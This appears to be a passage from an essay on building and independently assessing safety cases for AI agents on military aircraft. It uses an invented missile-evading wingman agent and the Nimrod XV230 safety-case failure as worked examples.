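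AMLAS leaves two gaps for a combat agent. First, it covers only the learned component and explicitly assumes that the wider safety process gave that component the right requirements. If the aircraft's safety team assumes that the AI team checked those requirements, nobody will have checked them. Second, AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples. In 2025 Calum Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL, but their example was a wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal without a collision. In October 2025 Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, clarified its position on AI that influences an aircraft's flight path in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, which it describes as informative guidance.

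### An invented example: a wingman that evades missiles

Everything in this example is invented. When an uncrewed wingman detects a missile, an agent takes over the steering for up to 20 seconds, then hands control back to the mission software. The maker's top claim is:

> Version 4 of the evasion agent is acceptable on this type of wingman, against the radar-guided missiles on an agreed list, above 10,000 feet, over sea or cleared land, alone or in formation with a crewed leader.

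The maker divides it into five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weakest link | Operating limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft drops below 10,000 feet on no more than one evasion in 10,000 | A proof about the monitor; 30,000 simulated evasions and 30 flights without a breach | The monitor relies on the reported height | The autopilot takes over if two independent height sensors differ by more than 200 feet |
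| The agent escapes at least 80% of listed missiles that the aircraft could escape | 135 escapes at 150 such test points, five on each flight | The missiles were simulated, using intelligence estimates | Listed missile types only |
| The simulator predicts the aircraft's path closely enough | 147 of 150 predictions, recorded before flight, fell within the agreed error | Only nine test points involved negative g | The flight software blocks negative g |
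| Operators switch the agent on only where its approval applies | 24 operators caught 57 of 60 planted errors | Trials lasted 40 minutes, but missions last hours | The agent switches off after an hour unless the operator renews it |
| The wingman comes within 500 feet of its leader on no more than one evasion in 10,000 | 2,000 simulated attacks on both aircraft, with 14 breaches | The evidence contradicts the claim | No use near crewed aircraft |

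An operating limit can undermine evidence gathered before it existed. Blocking negative g changes how the agent flies, so the maker has to repeat the simulated evasions and refly the nine test points that involved negative g. If the agent escaped at all nine before and now escapes at eight, the success rate the tests support falls from about 82% to about 81%, allowing for correlation between test points on the same flight. That is still high enough to support the claim, but another failure or two could have made it too low.

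### The claim that fails

The 14 breaches amount to 0.7% of the simulated attacks, 70 times the limit. They occur because the collision monitor assumes that the leader will continue its current turn, but a leader dodging a missile may reverse its turn without warning. The proof about the monitor is still mathematically correct, but it depends on this assumption, which fails when the leader reverses its turn.

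The maker could redesign the monitor, but that would take months. The authority instead removes formation flying from the approval and calculates how far apart the aircraft must be. If each can fly at up to 900 feet per second, the distance between them can shrink in 20 seconds by at most

2 × 900 × 20 = 36,000 feet

Adding the 500 feet of separation gives about six nautical miles. The authority sets the limit at seven to allow for delays and position errors. This limit does not depend on how well the agent flies. The flight software enforces it before each evasion and, if the leader's position is unknown, treats the leader as too close.

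Within seven miles, the wingman makes a fixed turn that the leader's pilot knows in advance. The fixed turn needs its own evidence, and it works less well. If it escapes half the missiles, and 40% of attacks come when the leader is that close, the overall escape rate falls from 80% to

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

The air force can now see what it loses under the restriction. The maker should also plan how to remove the restriction, as the UK Ministry of Defence asks AI projects that fall short of JSP 936 to plan how they will comply.

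The top claim as first written is true only if all five sub-claims are true, so an averaged score, like the one Sridhar and colleagues gave Air Sight, could have hidden this failure. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods can give implausible results.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

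An assurance case can have claims, evidence and signatures and still be worthless. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, entered a bay beside a fuel tank and ignited on a hot-air duct. The Military Aviation Authority says it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed.

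The safety case was supposed to find such dangers. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The authority's manual lists several of its errors:

| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
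| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

Crews and mechanics could have corrected most of these errors, but operators at the Nimrods' base did not know that the original safety case existed. The full version was accessible from a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

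In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave criticised three organisations. BAE Systems wrote most of the case and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, although it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was among these. The ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and later classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

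All three assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so the aircraft had flown for many of those years in a different configuration. In November 2004, four months before the team finished the case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but this warning did not change the conclusion.

The length and polish of a safety case are even less informative now, because a language model can draft hundreds of pages of orderly argument in minutes. Assessors can also use these models to compare a case with drawings and maintenance records. Someone should still inspect the aircraft, because the records may contain the same error as the case.

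### Who checks the case, and what they need to see

*RA 1205*, the British Military Aviation Authority's rule on air system safety cases, requires each case to have one owner at a time. For a new aircraft, the official responsible for the programme owns the case first. The duty holder, who is responsible for the flying, must take it over before service flights put anyone's life at risk. Development flying has a separate case, because a test crew in closely controlled conditions can rely on safeguards that an ordinary squadron lacks.

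The authority wants independent assessors to be free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, but lets the owner decide how to arrange the assessment. An owner who is behind schedule may prefer a lenient assessor. For a combat agent, three separations matter most:

- The people who choose the final tests should not work for the developers.
- The assessor should not depend on the maker or the programme office for pay, promotion or future contracts.
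- The person who accepts the risk should not be the one whom the service judges on delivering the aircraft on time.

Early technical reviews seldom meet this standard. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a ten-step process in which the head of the research team typically leads the initial review, and the next panel consists of team members and technical reviewers from the military customer. These reviews are a sensible way to decide which ideas to develop, but they should not count as independent evidence in an assurance case.

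An independent assessor also achieves little without skill, time and access, as QinetiQ's role showed. The wingman's assessor needs the agent and the simulator to run new encounters, along with the training records, the hazard list and the intelligence on which the simulated missiles are based. The assessor should also be able to interview crews and maintainers without their managers present.

The assessor also needs records of every failed, abandoned and repeated run. The assessor can check that the maker's list is complete by picking ten flights from the air force's own logs and comparing the recorded attempts with the list. The three wrong predictions in the example deserve more attention than the 147 right ones. If all three came from hard turns at low speed, the simulator has a specific weakness that the 98% success rate does not show.

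Before reading the evidence, the assessor and the owner should agree what would overturn the case:

- An unexplained drop below 10,000 feet would suspend the approval, because the monitor should have prevented it.
- A fault that can mislead both height sensors in the same way would also suspend it.
- New intelligence that a listed missile turns harder than its simulated version would remove that missile from the list.
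- A failed run that the maker had concealed would cast doubt on all the maker's evidence.

Agreeing on this list early makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

### Reviewing secret evidence

Classified evidence can still be reviewed independently. The Military Aviation Authority already tells owners that the safety case report should refer to most evidence and reproduce only what is critical to the argument. The wingman's report could therefore state that the agent meets its 80% requirement, while a classified annex gives the result for each missile type. An assessor with the right clearance would read the annex and check that it supports the claim.

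A maker that keeps its network's weights secret for commercial reasons can let the assessor run the agent on a sealed computer, using encounters that the assessor brings. The assessor then compares the agent's digital fingerprint with that of the version on the aircraft. These tests are enough to measure the agent's performance but are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, so the training records remain important.

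If one company supplies the agent and a rival supplies the flight software, neither may be willing to show its work to the other. A government team then has to see both companies' work, since faults such as mismatched units arise where the two products connect. The buyer should write the right to see this work into the contract before choosing a supplier, while it still has the power to insist.

The assessor's public or less classified statement should list what the assessor could not examine. Operating limits also need a classification low enough for every operator to read them. For example, the leader's pilot could die if not allowed to know about a seven-mile limit.

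### Accepting the remaining risk

The duty holder should sign for a specific risk. Fifty wingmen that each practise 100 evasions a year would make 5,000 a year in total. At the permitted rate of one height breach per 10,000 evasions, the fleet could have one breach every two years. The duty holder would be accepting the possible loss of one uncrewed aircraft in that time, over sea or cleared land.

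In war, a commander might want to use the agent within seven miles of the leader after all. In 1,000 attacks at that range, it would save about 800 wingmen, compared with 500 for the fixed turn, but would come too close to the leader about seven times. If one in ten of those close passes ended in a collision, saving the 300 extra wingmen would mean losing an average of 0.7 crewed jets. A commander could reasonably accept this for a particular operation. A more senior officer than the one who gave the routine approval should make the decision, and the leaders' pilots should know about it. The Military Aviation Authority lists such informed choices among the benefits of a clear safety case.

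In Britain, the owner of a case must formally review it at least every 12 months and when a new duty holder takes over. Design changes, new uses, accidents and new safety technology elsewhere in aviation should also prompt a review. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) likewise proposes continuous safety assurance throughout an AI system's life.

For an agent, an expiry date is safer than a review date, because an approval with only a review date can continue if nobody holds the review. The wingman's approval could lapse after 12 months, or as soon as engineers retrain the agent or change the monitor. The aircraft would then go back to the fixed turn until someone renewed the approval.

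### Whether the method invites one-sided argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to discount signs that it is not. Leveson argues they would find more hazards by trying to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave also complained that safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies, and recommended renaming them "risk cases". In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said safety cases should be succinct, be easy to understand and help people think.

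One reply is that people misused the method. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved XV230. But organisations already convinced the aircraft was safe might have used any other method just as badly.

A better reply is to make looking for objections part of the work. Def Stan 00-056 already requires contractors to look for counter-evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that engineers write possible objections, called defeaters, into the case and record how they resolved each one. In the wingman case, "the leader may reverse its turn" would be a defeater, and the 2,000 simulated attacks would show that it was a serious one. People who did not write the claims should look for defeaters, and their managers should reward them for finding problems.

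Abandoning written arguments would not remove the bias either. A checklist standard also rests on an argument, as Holloway and Graydon showed for DO-178C, but its users rarely see that argument or get to dispute it.

Neither side has much direct evidence about which method prevents more accidents. *Safety Cases* is a paper about how safety cases are supposed to meet their users' needs and which research methods could show whether they do. Meanwhile, an authority can test its own reviewers by giving them a practice case with a false statement, such as a claim that a bay has a fire detector when it has none, and seeing whether anyone checks the aircraft.
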